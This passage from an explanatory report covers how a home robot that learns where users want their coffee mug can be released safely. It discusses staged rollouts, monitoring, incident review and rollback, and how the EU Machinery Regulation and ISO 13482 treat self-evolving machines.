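A new version can first run in the background while the old version controls the arm. The manufacturer compares the distances the two versions choose and investigates any home where they differ by more than, say, 5 centimeters.

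Next, a few homes receive the update. The table covers one week in which each home orders three mugs of coffee a day and a faulty update causes a spill on one trip in 2,000. It also shows the chance that randomly chosen homes include at least one of the 3% of users who need the close route.

| Homes | Trips | Expected spills | Includes a user who needs the close route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 420 | 0.2 | 46% |
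| 100 | 2,100 | 1 | 95% |
| 1,000 | 21,000 | 11 | over 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 210,000 | 105 | over 99.9% |

Starting with 100 homes instead of 10,000 prevents about 104 spills in that week. But there is a 35% chance that none of the 100 homes has a spill, which would make the update look safe. The manufacturer should therefore monitor how close the mug comes to the laptop, which it can measure on every trip. It should also track failed handovers, corrections, emergency stops and sudden drops in requests. It should invite some users with unusual needs into the early stages instead of relying on chance to include them, and keep some homes on the old version for comparison.

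The manufacturer should also decide in advance which results will stop the release, because a team that chooses its thresholds after seeing the results can easily explain away a bad week. The release should stop if the robot comes closer than the 15-centimeter limit on any trip, or if failed handovers double among users with a confirmed need.

Staged release works for software that many homes share, but each robot's nightly changes affect only one home. The robot can check each of these changes against the user's confirmed answers before adopting it. Nguyen and colleagues report that developers increasingly use world models, which predict the results of a robot's actions, instead of people for such checks. This makes frequent checks practical, but if a world model predicts spills badly, the robot will adopt bad updates.

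### Reviewing incidents and rolling back

After a spill, the robot should stop learning and save its records before an update changes them. Reviewers then compare the planned path with the actual one and trace the planned distance back to the feedback that produced it. If the robot planned to pass at 18 centimeters but passed at 12, the likely cause is the camera or the arm. If it passed at 18 and the coffee still reached the laptop, the shared limit is too low in every home, so changing one user's setting would not fix the problem.

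Rolling back to an earlier software version may not be enough to undo a faulty update. Suppose an update makes the robot double the length of every push it measures. A user moves the mug from 30 to 25 centimeters, and the robot records 20. The old software will keep using that 20 unless the robot also stored the original sensor reading and the software version that interpreted it. The robot can use these to recalculate the distance; otherwise it has to ask the user again.

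A rollback should keep personal records and safety limits that are sound. If the same update had raised a safety limit from 15 to 18 centimeters after a spill, restoring the whole earlier version would bring back the weaker 15-centimeter limit.

### European rules for machines that keep learning

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), replaces the 2006 machinery directive from 20 January 2027. Machines placed on the market under the directive before that date may stay on sale.

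The regulation may not cover every household robot. It excludes household appliances for domestic use that fall under the EU's rules for low-voltage or radio equipment, and its introduction lists washing machines with Wi-Fi as an example. It doesn't define "household appliance", so the maker of a mug-carrying robot should first settle with the authorities whether the robot counts as one.

Where the regulation applies, several requirements match the design of a personalized robot closely:

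- The manufacturer's risk assessment must cover hazards that it can foresee from the machine's intended "self-evolving behaviour", a term the regulation doesn't define.
- Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazardous situation, even while the machine is learning.
- A self-evolving machine must stay within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times.
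- The machine must allow records of safety-related decisions to be kept for one year, and logs of interventions and safety-software versions for five.

The ban on hazardous changes is close to a legal version of the shared safety limit. However, the regulation defines a hazard as a potential source of injury or damage to health, which covers scalding someone but not merely ruining a laptop. The 15-centimeter limit may therefore go further than this rule requires.

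The regulation also gives manufacturers a reason to keep the safety layer fixed. An outside body must take part in assessing any self-evolving system that performs a safety function. If the safety layer is fixed and only the preferences change, the manufacturer can generally assess the robot without an outside body, unless the robot falls into another listed category.

The ergonomics requirement is the most relevant one for the user with the bad shoulder. Manufacturers must minimize discomfort and fatigue, allowing for differences in operators' size, strength and stamina. This supports designing for lids or a second approach route, but it doesn't entitle an individual to an exception from a safety limit.

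In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) moved the main requirements for high-risk AI in machines from the AI Act to the Machinery Regulation. The European Commission still has to write these requirements, which must apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) points out that the practical effect depends on what the Commission writes. Under the July regulation, an AI system intended solely for convenience or user assistance has no safety function. That probably covers software that learns which way a mug's handle should face, and it might cover software that only chooses distances above a fixed limit.

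### When learning calls for a new assessment

Under the Machinery Regulation, a change after sale requires a new assessment if it is a "substantial modification". A change meets this definition if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it, it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk, and it makes new protection necessary. The new protection must be either guards or protective devices that require changes to the safety control system, or measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough. The table applies this definition to the robot.

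| Change after sale | New assessment? |
|---|---|
| Corrections move the mug from 30 to 22 cm, as the manufacturer planned | No |
| An update that the original risk assessment covered | No |
| An unplanned update lets the robot carry hot oil, which requires a new protective device and changes to the safety controls | Yes |
| The owner makes the same change to their own robot for their own use | The owner doesn't have to carry one out |

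Planned learning therefore needs no new assessment each night, but the manufacturer has to consider its risks before the sale. Under the regulation, whoever makes a substantial modification must reassess the robot. The regulation doesn't specify who that is when a robot learns something dangerous that nobody planned. Even without a substantial modification, a manufacturer that has reason to believe its robot breaks the rules must immediately correct, withdraw or recall it. If the robot endangers people, the manufacturer must also inform the authorities.

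### The service robot standard

ISO 13482 is the international standard for robots in the home. The 2014 edition covers "personal care robots", according to *Robotics*, a project page of the German standards institute DIN. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has prepared a second edition, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, which extends to professional and commercial uses. ISO registered the final draft for approval in July 2025 but had not published the edition as of June 2026. The ISO summary mentions physical contact between people and robots and the reliability of safety functions, but not learning from users.

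Neither the summary nor the Machinery Regulation's requirements for learning machines address how closely a robot should follow one person's feedback, how soon it should recover from a mistaken correction, or whether it should serve people with unusual wishes as well as it serves everyone else. A robot could carry a mug at 15 centimeters for a year because of one accidental push and still meet every safety requirement described here, so testing for amplification is voluntary for now.
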